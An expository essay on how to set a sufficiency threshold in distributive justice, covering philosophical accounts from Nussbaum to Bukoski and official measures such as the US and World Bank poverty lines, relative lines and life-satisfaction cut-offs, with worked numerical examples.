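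A planner can keep expensive tastes, such as a taste for claret, from raising the floor by listing only goods that everybody needs. Davies (2023), in *What Do 'Humans' Need?*, objects that floors built on universal goods are either too low or fail to accommodate people with significant cognitive disabilities. For example, a short list such as food and shelter sets the floor too low, while a longer one that includes critical thinking fails to accommodate some people with these disabilities.

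### Duress and dignity

Axelsen and Nielsen (2015), in *Freedom from Duress*, set a higher floor, under which people have enough when they are free from duress. In law, duress is a serious threat that makes people less to blame for a crime they commit under it. Axelsen and Nielsen extend the term to any significant pressure that would stop a normal human being from succeeding in a central area of life, such as health, housing, education, political freedom or respectful relations with others. The floor concerns opportunities, so someone who turns down a good chance of an education is not below it.

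Axelsen and Nielsen defend the restriction to central areas with two imaginary societies that have the same overall level of welfare. In Succeedia, everyone has enough freedom in the central areas. In Squandaria, some people are in poor health, some have never learned to think critically, and others suffer disrespect. They make up the lost welfare by counting blades of grass. Axelsen and Nielsen think Succeedia is clearly better. If they are right, no floor on a single scale of wellbeing can be adequate, because the two societies would score the same.

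The example is less convincing from a contented grass-counter's point of view. Axelsen and Nielsen think the people of Squandaria would have a claim of justice to policies that expanded the central opportunities, even if that left less room for grass-counting, but some of them might end up less happy and see no gain. Axelsen and Nielsen's floor also includes a probability, because being free from duress means having a sufficient chance of success. A planner would have to decide how large that chance must be before deciding how many people may fall short of it.

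Martha Nussbaum bases her threshold on human dignity. As Axelsen and Nielsen explain in *Capabilitarian Sufficiency*, she lists ten central capabilities, or things people are actually able to do and be. They include life, bodily health, practical reason, affiliation, play and control over one's environment. Each has a level below which a person can't function in a "truly human way". Eating enough to survive, for example, would suffice for an animal but is less than dignity requires. A surplus of one capability can't make up for a lack of another, so better health care doesn't compensate people for losing their political rights.

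The level therefore depends on a judgement about what dignity involves, and people disagree about that. Amartya Sen refuses to draw up a permanent list of capabilities, partly because he thinks people should help decide through public discussion which ones count. Nussbaum acknowledges that it is hard to say how far an adequate level of a capability must also be an equal one. An adequate share of the vote seems to require an equal share, whereas a house can be adequate even if the neighbours have a bigger one. Axelsen and Nielsen conclude that the sufficient level has to be worked out separately for different kinds of capability.

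Ten floors are also harder to meet than one. If 1% of people fall below each floor, and falling below one is unrelated to falling below another, almost 10% of people fall below at least one. If the same people fall below all ten, the figure is only 1%. A planner who accepts Nussbaum's ban on trade-offs has to say whether α limits the share of people below each floor or the share below at least one.

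### The judgement of an observer

One can ask somebody to judge whether a life is acceptable, rather than list what it must contain. Crisp sets the floor at the point where an impartial spectator would no longer feel compassion. He suggested that eighty years of high-quality life is enough for any being, which is far above subsistence and above what most people in history have had.

Benbaji objects that the spectator's feelings must have reasons, so one can still ask why compassion stops at that level and not at another. A good answer would justify the floor without the spectator, and if there isn't one, the floor depends on how a particular philosopher imagines the spectator's feelings. Compassion is also an uncertain guide to who is badly off. A rich man who has just lost his wife attracts a lot of it, while someone who has quietly lived in a damp flat for thirty years may attract very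 little.

Hassoun (2021), in *Sufficiency and the Minimally Good Life*, says that few well-developed accounts of the threshold exist and that they give policymakers too little guidance, so she offers a procedure for finding the threshold. Her full definition, on the Happiness and Well-Being project page *Nicole Hassoun (PI) (Philosophy, Binghamton University)*, is that people must have an adequate range of the conditions they need for relationships, pleasures, knowledge, meaningful pursuits and other worthwhile activities. The standard is what a reasonable and caring person would set as the least anyone can justifiably aspire to.

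The test is to think of someone we know almost nothing about, such as a newborn baby, and ask what that person will need. The good things in the life must compensate for its pains and losses well enough that nobody would seriously doubt it could be lived happily. The judge doesn't have to prefer this life to their own, and many fortunate people wouldn't. But Hassoun requires judges to put themselves in the other person's place and be content to live the life they call good enough. This makes it harder to set a stingy standard for other people, which is an advantage over relying on a spectator.

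Hassoun accepts that real judges' experiences and ideologies will lead them to disagree, and she hopes that deliberation will narrow their differences. They could still disagree widely, since "adequate", "reasonable" and "serious doubt" all leave room for judgement. According to PhilEvents' *Author Meets Critics*, she argues in her later book, *A Minimally Good Life*, that we must help others reach this standard when we can do so without sacrificing our own ability to live well enough. That limit would still allow large sacrifices for small gains. In Knight's case, where the line is at 100, a person at 200 could lose 100 units so that another at 99 could gain one.

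*Minimally good life and the human right to health* argues that Hassoun's case for a right to essential medicines faces problems once she specifies the period over which a life is judged to be good enough. Suppose someone has sixty good years and then five made miserable by illness. Their life as a whole may still be good enough, so a floor applied to whole lives might provide no reason to treat the illness.

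### Contentment

The highest of these floors is contentment. Frankfurt holds that people have enough money when they are content, or have good reason to be content, with having no more than they do. Robert Huseby also appeals to contentment. Setting the floor there explains well why inequality above it is unimportant, because people who are content with what they have don't have much of a complaint that others have more.

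It is much harder to explain why everyone below a floor of contentment should come first. In *Capabilitarian Sufficiency*, Axelsen and Nielsen doubt that it is critically important, as a matter of justice, that nobody be discontented. A successful lawyer who will never be satisfied until she becomes a judge is below a purely subjective floor. A more serious problem is that such a floor can count deprived people as having enough. Corvino (2019), in *Utility, Priorities, and Quiescent Sufficiency*, describes how people who have always been deprived get used to it and lower their expectations. Many of them would be above the floor because they have stopped hoping for anything better. Frankfurt can answer that their contentment is unreasonable, but then he needs a separate account of what it is reasonable to be content with, and that account would set the level of the floor.

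### The dilemma of high and low floors

The proposals fail in a way Paula Casal identified in 2007. Sufficientarians usually claim that getting people to the threshold is especially important and that inequalities above it don't matter to justice. It is hard to defend the first claim if the threshold is high, and the second if it is low.

Suppose contentment begins at 7 on the 0 to 10 scale. A planner who gives strict priority to getting everyone to that level must bring 99 people down from 9 to 7 if that is the only way to raise one person from 6.9 to 7, which is the kind of sacrifice Knight objected to. If the floor is bare survival, at 2, the risk-constrained rule can leave half the population at 2.1 to raise the average slightly.

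A planner can avoid much of the trouble with a low floor by also caring about distribution above it. This fits Casal's conclusion, as reported in *How Sufficient is Sufficiency?* (Farrelly, 2007), that sufficiency can supplement equality and priority but can't replace them. A high floor has no similar remedy. The planner must either give up strict priority for people below it or accept large losses for the sake of people who are only slightly dissatisfied.

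Corvino's solution is to make the line temporary. While anyone is below it, justice is concerned only with getting people over it. Once everyone has crossed, some other principle, such as equality, applies instead. If someone falls below again, or new needs lead people to adopt a higher line, the original priority returns. This would allow a rich society to object to inequality between billionaires and people who barely have enough.

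But in any large population, rare diseases and accidents will always leave somebody below the line. Corvino's other principle, equality, might then never apply, and the society could spend everything it has on harder and harder cases. A positive α would help, because a planner could set the line aside whenever no more than, say, 0.1% of people were below it, and pursue equality instead.

### More than one floor

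Another response to Casal is to set several thresholds. Timmer (2021), in *Thresholds in Distributive Justice*, distinguishes views with two or more thresholds on one scale from views, such as Nussbaum's, with a separate threshold for each of several goods. Nielsen (2019), in *What is Wrong with Sufficiency?*, argues that multiple thresholds can solve the dilemma. A low threshold can cover the most urgent hardship while a higher one covers the rest.

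Benbaji's version puts several lines on one scale. A benefit matters more when more lines lie above the person who receives it, so someone whose life is not worth living has priority over someone whose life is merely bad. But between two people with the same number of lines above them, only the size of the benefit counts. In his example, Alice has five painful years left and Bob has three, and a scarce medicine could give one of them a perfectly happy year. On Crisp's view, Bob should get it because he is worse off. Benbaji sees no reason to prefer either, since both are very badly off and Alice has to bear her pain for longer. He admits that many people would favour Bob.

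Benbaji gives the lines no absolute priority, so a planner who uses them needs a weight for each as well as a level. Suppose that people are badly off below zero, and that a policy would lower Alice from −9 to −10 and raise Bob from −4 to −1. With one line at zero, the policy is an improvement because Bob gains three points and Alice loses one. If there is another line at −5, Alice is below both lines and Bob is below only one. The policy then becomes worse overall only if a point for Alice counts more than three times as much as a point for Bob, and placing a line at −5 doesn't determine how much more her points count.

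The risk-constrained rule can also take two floors, each with its own α. This would be useful in the earlier example of 1,000 people, where policy A puts everyone at 6, B puts 950 at 8 and 50 at 3, and C puts 990 at 7 and 10 at 2.

| Floors and tolerated risks | Admissible policies | Policy chosen |
|---|---|---|
| floor of 5, α of 2% | A, C | C |
| floor of 2.5, α of zero | A, B | B |
| both | A | A |

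With only the higher floor, the planner leaves ten people at 2, which the lower floor rules out. Using both floors takes some account of how far people fall short, which a single headcount ignores, but the planner must set four numbers instead of two. A planner who kept adding floors would end up with something very like a prioritarian curve drawn in steps, and would have to justify each step separately.

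The extra line may also be an upper limit. Hickey (2023), in *Sufficiency, Limits, and Multi-Threshold Views*, argues that sufficientarians have good reason to adopt one, because they tend to discuss what people are owed and neglect who must provide it. He imagines ten people who share 30 units of a resource and are each entitled to 2. Nobody can then have more than 12, which is their own 2 plus the 10 left over after everyone has received 2. Raising the entitlement to 2.5 lowers this maximum to 7.5, and raising it to 3 lowers the maximum to 3, so everyone must have the same amount. A planner can use this arithmetic to see what a proposed floor would leave for everyone else, though it doesn't show which floor is right.

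Hickey also describes Huseby's 2020 suggestion that the two sufficientarian claims refer to different lines. The lower line marks the level that is especially important to reach, and the upper line, perhaps much higher, marks the point where claims of justice stop. This deals with Casal's dilemma as she stated it. But people between the lines still have claims, and Huseby gives them absolute priority over everyone above the upper line. If that line is high, people above it could still have to bear large losses for small gains to people below it.

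### Rawls's objection and Waldron's reply

John Rawls doubted that one could choose a minimum independently. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), he asked which principles people would agree on if they didn't know their place in society. His answer included the difference principle, which allows inequalities only if they benefit the least advantaged. In section 49, he considered a rival that keeps his principles of equal liberty and fair opportunity but then maximises average utility subject to a guaranteed minimum. This is the risk-constrained rule with those two principles added and a tolerated risk of zero.

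Rawls objected that supporters of a floor rule leave it to intuition how to set the minimum and how to adjust it as circumstances change. Someone who weighs the considerations and arrives at a figure may be following Rawls's own difference principle without noticing. If so, the floor rule is no real alternative to that principle, because the principle determined the minimum.

The worked example shows how this could happen. A planner who sets the floor at 6 because policy A would give everyone at least 6 has found the highest level that any policy can guarantee. The instruction to maximise the average then makes no difference, since only A is admissible. A planner who sets the floor at 4 because people below 4 go hungry has an independent reason. Adding a policy that puts everyone at 6.5 would distinguish the two planners. If the floor rises to 6.5, the planner is relying on the difference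 principle, but if it stays at 4, Rawls's suspicion is unfounded.

Jeremy Waldron defended an independent minimum in 1986. Rawls had argued that people making a permanent commitment would reject utilitarianism, for fear that they couldn't keep to it if they turned out to be the losers. *Social minimum*, a set of Pomona College course notes, explains that Waldron asked what they would choose if utilitarianism came with a guaranteed minimum. The minimum removes the fear of losing, and above it people have a lot to gain from a higher average. Pomona College's *What About a Social Minimum?* adds that Waldron based his minimum on what people need, whereas the difference principle compares the positions of different classes. In Waldron's view, people in desperate need can't be expected to keep to an agreement that leaves them in it, so Rawls's concern about commitment helps to set the level of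 the minimum.

Waldron's minimum answers the charge that anyone who sets a minimum must be borrowing the difference principle, but it is fairly low and has to specify which needs count. Emergencies could push it lower still. Pomona College's *Rawls and a social minimum* records a class discussion of wars and other disasters in which a utilitarian society would sacrifice individuals, such as through a military draft. A minimum that applied even then would protect people from very little. The alternative is to set lower floors for different emergencies, each of which would need its own justification.

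Rawls returned to the subject in *Justice as Fairness: A Restatement* (2001), where he called the rival principle restricted utility. He argued that people can fail to keep a commitment in two ways. They may become resentful and ready to resist, which a minimum that covers essential needs might prevent. Or they may withdraw from political life and stop regarding the society's principles as their own. He thought the least advantaged would withdraw unless they saw that others accept larger shares only on terms that also benefit those with less. Whether a needs-based minimum leads to withdrawal is partly a factual question. If it does, a utilitarian could raise the minimum until people no longer felt left out, but that level would probably depend on how much others had.

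### Is every level arbitrary?

Richard Arneson's objection, quoted by Benbaji, applies to all these proposals: "Why here and not higher or lower?" Arneson sees only a smooth range of levels at which people can flourish, and denies that we can identify any point, or even a broad band, as enough. On this view, "badly off" works like "tall". Once we know everyone's height, calling some people tall adds no information, and it would be odd to give the word great moral weight.

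Benbaji replies that some important moral distinctions depend on a threshold. On a popular view, a being is a person if certain capacities are strong enough, and killing a person is murder. Nobody complains that a small difference in those capacities makes too large a moral difference. He thinks critics beg the question when they call the step across the line small, because the step from a bad life to a good one is large by definition. The comparison shows that thresholds are not absurd in general, but it doesn't show that "badly off" works like "person" rather than like "tall", which a prioritarian would say is the point in dispute.

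Part of the objection is only about vagueness. A planner may have good reason to think that people start going without essential food somewhere between 3.5 and 4.5, but no reason to prefer 4 to 4.1. Timmer points out that people can agree on clear cases of deprivation without agreeing on an exact poverty line. He suggests that one might treat levels in the unclear range as below the threshold, put the burden of proof on those who think they are above it, or leave them to decision-makers' discretion. Nielsen argues that a theory of sufficiency only has to identify a range in which a plausible threshold could lie.

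Vagueness about the floor often doesn't change which policy is chosen. If α is zero in the worked example, every floor above 3 and up to 6 leads to policy A, so a planner who is unsure between 3.5 and 4.5 doesn't need a more exact figure. If the uncertain range is 2.5 to 3.5, the choice switches from B to A just above 3, and the planner has to use one of Timmer's methods. Treating unclear levels as below the threshold would mean using the top of the range, 3.5, and choosing A. This protects more people but lowers total wellbeing by 1,750 points.

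Hickey adds that a threshold can be legally or politically defensible even if it is in some sense metaphysically arbitrary. For example, nobody thinks that people become competent on their eighteenth birthday, but a fixed voting age is easy to check and hard to manipulate. That is a good reason to choose an exact number once the range is known, but it doesn't justify a voting age of 18 over one of 40, or a survival floor over a floor of contentment.

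Arneson's denial that there is even a broad band is therefore the more serious part of his objection. Answering it requires a reason for placing the floor within a particular range. The proposals from agony to contentment do give such reasons, but they support different ranges. If one planner thinks the floor should be around 2 because people need food, and another thinks it should be around 7 because people should be content, they disagree about what a floor is for. Averaging the two would give 4.5, which neither reason supports.

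### A floor as insurance against moral error

In *Moral Uncertainty and Distributive Sufficiency*, Bukoski (2021) tries to find a level without first settling which theory of justice is true. He assumes that people who are unsure about morality should maximise expected choiceworthiness. That means estimating how good or bad each act would be according to each theory, multiplying each estimate by their confidence in that theory, adding up the results, and choosing the act with the highest total.

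The main risk is having no minimum at all. Some libertarians hold that it is wrong to tax people even to provide for others' basic needs. If a government follows them and they are mistaken, it very seriously wrongs people in poverty. If it taxes people for a modest minimum and the libertarians are right, it also does wrong, but Bukoski thinks this wrong is less serious. This argument gives weaker support to redistribution towards people who are already comfortable, because losing a given amount of resources does less harm to someone who has more. Bukoski concludes that a version of the sufficiency principle with a low or moderate threshold is the best compromise between libertarian, sufficientarian and egalitarian theories.

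A simplified version with invented figures shows how this could fix a level. Let x be a person's resources on a scale from 0 to 10. If justice requires helping that person, failing to help is a wrong of size 10 − x. If justice forbids taxing others to pay for the help, doing so is a wrong of size 6. With confidence p that help is required, the government should help whenever

p × (10 − x) > (1 − p) × 6

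At p = 50%, everyone below 4 should get help, so 4 is the floor. The two moral risks are equal at that point, so the choice of floor is not arbitrary.

But the floor is sensitive to p, dropping to 1 at 40% and rising to 6 at 60%. Bukoski acknowledges that people will disagree about the best threshold because their confidence in the rival theories differs, and he leaves room for pragmatic compromise. He also admits that people's confidence is rarely so precise. The sizes of the wrongs are just as uncertain. Comparing a violation of property rights with a failure to relieve poverty requires a common scale, which the theories don't provide. If the wrong of taxation were 9 instead of 6, the floor at 50% confidence would be 1.

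Some philosophers, including Brian Weatherson and Elizabeth Harman, whom Bukoski cites, deny that moral uncertainty affects what one ought to do. Others worry about a regress, since anyone unsure about justice may also be unsure how to respond to that uncertainty. Theories that give one aim absolute priority raise a further problem. A planner with even 1% confidence that preventing agony outweighs everything else would, if they took that claim at face value, have to act on it whenever agony was at stake. To reach a moderate floor, the planner must cap the weight that any one theory can have, and the argument for a floor doesn't determine where the cap should be.

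## How is a floor turned into a number?

Governments and international bodies have set floors for decades without settling these arguments. They usually start from something they can measure, such as the price of food, and work up to a figure in steps. Some steps are arithmetic, but others require somebody to decide how much is enough, and those decisions are easy to overlook once the figure is in use.

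### A food budget multiplied by three

The US poverty line began in 1963 and 1964 as the work of Mollie Orshansky, an economist at the Social Security Administration. She wanted to compare the risk of low income among different kinds of families with children, and had no plan to define poverty for the whole country. Fisher (1992), in *The Development of the Orshansky Poverty Thresholds and Their Subsequent History*, reconstructed her method from her own papers and the records of government committees. For a family of three or more, it has three steps:

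1. Take the cost of a minimal diet. Orshansky thought food was the only necessity with a generally accepted standard of adequacy, so she used the Department of Agriculture's food plans.
2. Find the share of income that families spend on food. A 1955 survey put it at about one third of after-tax income, averaged over families at all income levels.
3. Assume that a family forced to economise cuts food and everything else by the same proportion. Food then stays at one third of its spending, so the line is three times the cost of the diet.

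For a family of four that did not live on a farm, this gave $3,130 a year in 1963.

The first value judgement is the choice of diet. The department had four food plans, and Orshansky calculated lines from the two cheapest. The economy plan was meant for "temporary or emergency use when funds are low" and cost 75–80% as much as the low-cost plan. A family that spent only that much on food had about an even chance of a fair diet or better, and one chance in ten of a good one. In 1965 the Office of Economic Opportunity, which ran much of President Johnson's War on Poverty, adopted the lines based on the economy plan. A Social Security memo that year described the higher lines, based on the low-cost plan, as "a minimum adequate standard".

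The multiplier matters just as much, though it looks more technical. A Bureau of Labor Statistics survey implied a multiplier of just over four, but Orshansky preferred the Department of Agriculture's survey, which used a detailed checklist of foods and usually recorded more spending on them. One can work out from her published lines what a family of four would have needed under each combination.

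| Food plan | Multiplied by three | Multiplied by four |
|---|---|---|
| Economy | $3,130 | $4,173 |
| Low-cost | $4,005 | $5,340 |

The highest figure is 71% above the lowest, and a careful economist could have defended any of the four. The third step is harder to defend because Orshansky had no data showing that families cut food and other spending equally. The method assumes that a family with just enough for food also has just enough for rent, clothing and medicine.

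Orshansky also made a smaller decision that resembles choosing a tolerated risk, α. Older children eat more, so a family's food costs depend on the children's ages. For each type of family with children, she picked a combination of ages with higher food costs than two thirds of such families had. The remaining third could need more food than the poverty line allowed for.

An alternative to starting with food was the Bureau of Labor Statistics' family budget, which, according to The Century Foundation, was meant to cover health, the nurture of children and participation in community activities. The bureau placed this "moderate" standard above subsistence. Choosing between the economy food plan and this budget is much like choosing between a floor of basic needs and one of the higher floors that philosophers have proposed.

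Orshansky called her line "arbitrary, but not unreasonable". Fisher thinks it matched a rough consensus, since eight of twelve expert poverty lines for a family of four from 1959 to 1964 fell between $3,000 and $3,500. A later estimate based on opinion polls put the public's figure for 1963 at $3,108. A multiplier of four would have put the line well outside the experts' range, so the line may have been accepted as much for its plausible result as for its method.

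Since 1969 officials have raised the U.S. poverty line mainly in step with prices. The Department of Health and Human Services publishes a simplified version for deciding who qualifies for aid. In 2025 it was $32,150 for a family of four in the 48 contiguous states.

### The median of poor countries' lines

The World Bank builds its international poverty line out of the lines that national governments have already set. In June 2025 it raised the line from $2.15 to $3.00 per person a day. These are international dollars, which adjust for differences in prices between countries, and each buys what a US dollar bought in the United States in 2021. The World Bank's *June 2025 Update to Global Poverty Lines* (2025) and Our World in Data's *$3 a day* (2025) explain the calculation:

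1. Collect national poverty lines and select one per country, as close as possible to 2021. The database has 1,747 lines from 163 countries, according to the World Bank's Data Blog.
2. Convert each line into international dollars by finding the level of consumption that reproduces the country's official poverty rate. In Ethiopia that rate was 23.5% in 2015, and 23.5% of people consumed $2.59 a day or less, so Ethiopia's line is $2.59.
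3. Keep only the countries that the World Bank classed as low-income at the time of their latest line, which left 23.
4. Take the median and round it to the nearest ten cents. The median was Burkina Faso's line of $3.04, which became $3.00.

Most of the value judgements are made before the median is calculated. Low-income countries typically price a basket of food that people actually eat and add an allowance for other needs, so each government has already faced decisions like Orshansky's. The World Bank then decides which countries' judgements to use. The median line is $4.20 a day for lower-middle-income countries and $8.30 for upper-middle-income countries. Even among low-income countries, the lines range from about $1.50 to $5, so the median is a compromise between very different standards.

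The 2025 change raised the extreme poverty line to $3.00, whereas inflation alone would have raised it to $2.38. Our World in Data calculates that about 540 million people lived below $2.38 in 2024, compared with 817 million below $3.00. The change therefore classified about 277 million more people as extremely poor than an inflation adjustment would have.

The World Bank denies that the higher line reflects higher ambitions. Several low-income countries, mostly in West Africa, had adopted surveys that recorded more of what households consume. *Global Poverty Revisited Using 2021 PPPs and New Data on Consumption*, by Foster, Jolliffe and colleagues, explains that countries often raise their national lines after such a change to suit the new data. That is reasonable within each country, because a line of $2 in a survey that misses a third of consumption corresponds to $3 in one that misses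 nothing. But the new line fits less well in a country that still uses an older survey, where some people will fall below it only because the survey missed part of what they consumed. Critics also object to changing the line at all. The India Forum's *Oops! ... The World Bank Did it Again* (2025) points out that a commission chaired by the economist Anthony Atkinson had advised the World Bank not to change it until 2030.

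Others think the line is much too low. The economists Pritchett and Viarengo want a second, upper-bound line of $21.50 a day in 2017 prices, because a country with almost nobody below $3.00 can appear to have solved poverty while most of its people are still far from secure. Minfin's *Світовий банк пояснив, чому рівень крайньої бідності $3 досі необхідний* (2026) reports that World Bank economists defended the low line in August 2026. They argued that a $30 line would shift attention to countries like Slovakia and Hungary, where many people are just below that level. They added that development aid had dropped by about 30% in two years, and that even if all of it went to poor people as cash, it would cover only a third of what is needed to end extreme poverty. This is a good argument for helping the poorest first, but it doesn't show that someone on $4 a day has enough, so a planner could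 accept it and still want a higher floor for judging whether a policy is acceptable.

### Fixed and relative floors

A floor can be fixed, keeping the same purchasing power whatever happens to other people's incomes, or relative, set as a share of what people in the society typically have. The European Union sets its main threshold at 60% of each country's median income, after taxes and benefits and adjusted for household size. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, often uses 50%. The median is the income of the person in the middle, so it doesn't change if only the richest people gain.

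The floor is simple to calculate once someone has chosen a percentage of the median, but no theory provides that percentage. The choice matters a good deal, as does the fact that the floor moves with the median. If a recession lowers the incomes of four out of five equally large groups in a country, the median can fall and lower the floor with it.

| Daily income | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Poorest fifth | $10 | $10 |
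| Second fifth | $17 | $16.50 |
| Middle fifth | $30 | $27 |
| Fourth fifth | $40 | $35 |
| Richest fifth | $80 | $70 |
| Floor at 60% of the median | $18 | $16.20 |
| Share below that floor | 40% | 20% |
| Share below a fixed floor of $18 | 40% | 40% |

Measured poverty halves under the relative floor although nobody's income has risen. People in the second fifth have lost 50 cents a day, but they are now above the floor because it dropped by $1.80. Growth can be just as misleading in the other direction. If every income in the first column doubled, the floor would double too and 40% of people would still be below it, though none would be below $18. A floor at 50% of the median would have been $15 before the recession, with only 20% of people below it.

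This is a particular problem for a risk-constrained policy, because the policy can move the floor it has to meet. With a tolerated risk of 20%, a planner could pass the test by taking $2 a day from everyone in the middle fifth and throwing the money away. The median would drop to $28 and the floor to $16.80, just under the second fifth's $17. Giving the second fifth another dollar a day would be much better, but both policies satisfy the constraint.

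The case for a relative floor is that people need different things in different societies. Adam Smith counted something as a necessity if custom made it indecent for respectable people, even of the lowest rank, to go without it. Someone who can't afford a phone may be unable to apply for a job in a country where employers expect to call applicants, but could still apply in a country where few people own phones. Governments seem to agree, since richer countries generally set higher poverty lines. On Our World in Data's comparable scale, the line is $1.48 a day in the Democratic Republic of Congo and $43.16 in Norway.

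A fixed floor is better for telling whether hardship has increased. People who go hungry suffer no less when their neighbours are hungry too, but a relative floor can hide their hardship in a recession because it falls with the median. Poverty can still be abolished under a relative floor, despite a common objection that it can't. If the two poorest groups in the example rose to $18 while the median stayed at $30, nobody would be below 60% of the median.

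The two kinds of floor also overlap. Orshansky called her line "relatively absolute" because its multiplier of three came from the spending of the whole population. The World Bank treats its line as fixed, but derives it from national lines that tend to rise with income. It also publishes a societal poverty line that combines the two kinds. In 2017 prices, this line was the higher of two amounts, $2.15 or the sum of $1.15 and half the median. If the median fell from $10 to $9, the societal line would fall from $6.15 to $5.65, or about 8%, while a purely relative line would fall 10%. In a poor country, the $2.15 minimum would still protect people.

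The table gives recent values for the main official lines. Apart from the American figure, the amounts are per person in 2021 international dollars.

| Line | How officials set it | Value |
|---|---|---|
| World Bank, extreme poverty | median of 23 low-income countries' lines | $3.00 a day |
| World Bank, lower-middle-income countries | median of those countries' lines | $4.20 a day |
| World Bank, upper-middle-income countries | median of those countries' lines | $8.30 a day |
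| United States, family of four | food-based line of the 1960s, updated for prices | $32,150 a year (2025) |
| France | 60% of median income | $31.98 a day |
| United Kingdom | 60% of median income | $32.45 a day |
| Germany | 60% of median income | $39.23 a day |

The World Bank's *Poverty* page estimates that 811 million people are below the $3.00 line in 2026. About 3.7 billion were below $8.30 in 2025, according to the World Bank's *Poverty & Inequality Update* (2025).

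### Cut-offs on reported life satisfaction

All these floors concern money, which is only a means to wellbeing. Some governments also ask people directly how their lives are going. The UK's Office for National Statistics asks, "Overall, how satisfied are you with your life nowadays?", on a scale from 0 (not at all) to 10 (completely). It groups the answers into four bands: 0–4, 5–6, 7–8 and 9–10. Treating the lowest band as unacceptable means setting f at 5.

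In *Individual utilities of life satisfaction reveal inequality aversion unrelated to political alignment*, Cooper, Fredrich and colleagues (2025) analysed figures for 2023, when average life satisfaction in the UK was 7.45 and 94% of people reported 5 or higher. The country as a whole would therefore meet a floor of 5 if α were 10%, but not if it were 5%.

Gallup, the polling company, asks people to imagine a ladder from the worst possible life (0) to the best possible life (10), and to say which step they are on now and which they expect to be on in five years. It classes people as thriving if they answer at least 7 for now and at least 8 for the future, as suffering if both answers are 4 or lower, and as struggling otherwise. Someone on step 3 who expects to reach step 5 is therefore classed as struggling, even though someone on step 4 who expects to stay there is classed as suffering.

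Both organisations set their cut-off just above 4, but Gallup leaves people out of its lowest category if they are hopeful enough about the future. That makes sense for tracking a country's mood, but a government could meet a policy floor defined this way by raising people's hopes without improving their lives. Neither cut-off comes from a theory of what makes a life unacceptable, and two people may not mean the same thing by a 4.

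### The neutral point

A planner who wants to set the floor at a life barely worth living has to find the neutral point on the scale, where life is no better for the person than not existing. Researchers can look for it by asking people how much time in a bad state they would give up for a shorter time in a better one. A person who would give up all of it treats the bad state as no better than death. In an earlier study by Tessa Peasgood and colleagues that used such trade-offs, participants rated death as equivalent to about 2 out of 10.

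The neutral point affects the total as well as the floor. Suppose one programme gives a person ten extra years of life at 3, and another raises ten people from 6 to 8 for one year. The first is worth 30 points if the neutral point is 0 but only 10 if it is 2, while the second is worth 20 wherever the neutral point is. The better choice therefore depends on the neutral point, which few surveys ask about.

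Cooper and colleagues' results cast doubt on a neutral point of 2. They recruited 300 people online in April 2025, matched by quota to the UK population on age, sex and party, and kept 297 responses. Participants read about five imaginary people and guessed how satisfied each would be. The best-off loved their job, family and sports, while the worst-off was too ill to work, always lonely and often struggling to pay the bills. The median ratings were 10, 8, 6, 4 and 2, which gave participants a shared idea of what the numbers meant.

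Participants then chose between a certain outcome and a gamble that could end better or worse. In the medical version, only their own life was at stake. In the policy version, they chose for a whole population, knowing that the policy would affect them too but not whether they would gain or lose. The chance of the worse outcome started at one in two. If participants refused the gamble, the chance dropped to one in five, one in ten, one in 100 and so on, down to one in a million.

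The method assumes that people maximise expected utility. If someone is indifferent when the chance of the worse outcome is p, then

U(certain) = p × U(worse) + (1 − p) × U(better)

where U is utility. Cooper and colleagues measure caution by how much the possible loss matters compared with the possible gain:

λ = (U(certain) − U(worse)) / (U(better) − U(certain)) = (1 − p)/p

A λ of 1 means that the loss and the gain matter equally, so the person would just accept an even chance of each. The study estimates p as a point between the last odds the person refused and the first odds they accepted. Someone who refuses a one-in-two chance of the loss but accepts one in five has a λ of 2.2. Refusing one in five and accepting one in ten gives a λ of 6.1, and refusing one in ten and accepting one in 100 gives 30.6.

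| Certain outcome | Gamble | Median λ, own life | Median λ, policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4, with a risk of death | 2.2 | 30.6 |
| 4 | 6, with a risk of 2 | 2.2 | 6.1 |
| 6 | 8, with a risk of 4 | 2.2 | 6.1 |
| 8 | 10, with a risk of 6 | 2.2 | 6.1 |

Most participants at 2 refused to risk death for just any chance of reaching 4. Ordinary caution can't explain the refusals, because anyone who thought life at 2 was no better than death would have had nothing to lose. On a scale where death is 0 and life at 4 is 1, life at 2 scores about 0.68 based on the median answer about people's own lives, and about 0.97 based on the median answer about policy.

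Still, the evidence against a neutral point of 2 is inconclusive. About a third of participants showed no aversion to the gamble with their own lives, and some may have refused it for the sake of their families. The study also didn't include any states worse than death. Cooper and colleagues call for more work on the bottom of the scale. Until that work is done, a planner who sets the floor at the neutral point has reason to consider any value from 0 to about 2.

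The study also bears on whether people see a line anywhere on the scale. When gambles with death are excluded, 79% of participants were averse to risk in their own lives and 87% were averse to inequality, and neither attitude was related to their politics. But the median λ for policy is 6.1 at each of levels 4, 6 and 8. Multiplying the medians at 4 and 6 makes the step from 2 to 4 worth about 37 times as much as the step from 6 to 8. The resulting prioritarian curve is very steep, but no level stands out as the point where priority begins. The results don't support a sharp line at the official cut-off, though the test could have missed a mild kink because the levels were two points apart and the gaps between the odds were large.

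Cooper and colleagues used the curves to find the level of satisfaction that, if everyone had it, would be as good as the UK's actual distribution. It ranged from 6.99, using the average of people's choices about their own lives, to 5.69, using the median of their choices about policy. But people may give very small probabilities too much weight. Adjusting for this with figures from an earlier experiment shrank the gap between these levels and the 7.45 average from 0.46–1.76 points to 0.30–0.74. The adjustment is a value judgement, because it treats some of people's caution as a mistake. Cooper and colleagues note that this judgement could drastically change what policymakers, or AI systems that advise them, recommend.

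### How the measure changes who is below the floor

Measures of what people can do or have fall between money and reported satisfaction, and are closer to Nussbaum's capabilities than either. The best known is the global Multidimensional Poverty Index, from the United Nations Development Programme and the Oxford Poverty and Human Development Initiative. It gives equal weight to health, education and living standards, and counts people as poor if their deprivations add up to at least a third of the total weight. A person can reach a third by living in a household with a malnourished member and a child out of school, or by lacking all six items in the living-standards group, which include electricity, sanitation and clean cooking fuel. The index therefore needs a threshold for each item, a set of weights and a threshold for the total.

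The global poverty index counts more people than the World Bank's lowest line does. *Global poverty index rises for first time since its 2010 creation* (The Korea Times, 2026) reports 1.2 billion people in acute poverty across 108 developing countries, only 13 of which had new data. An October 2026 World Bank brief on India allows a comparison within one country (described in The Tribune's *India's extreme poverty declines from 27.1% to 2.6% in 12 years*).

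| Measure | Period | Share of Indians below the floor |
|---|---|---|
| Less than $3.00 a day | 2023 | 2.6% |
| Less than $4.20 a day | 2023 | 16.1% |
| World Bank's multidimensional measure | 2022–23 | 15.5% |
| Global Multidimensional Poverty Index | 2019–21 | 16.4% |

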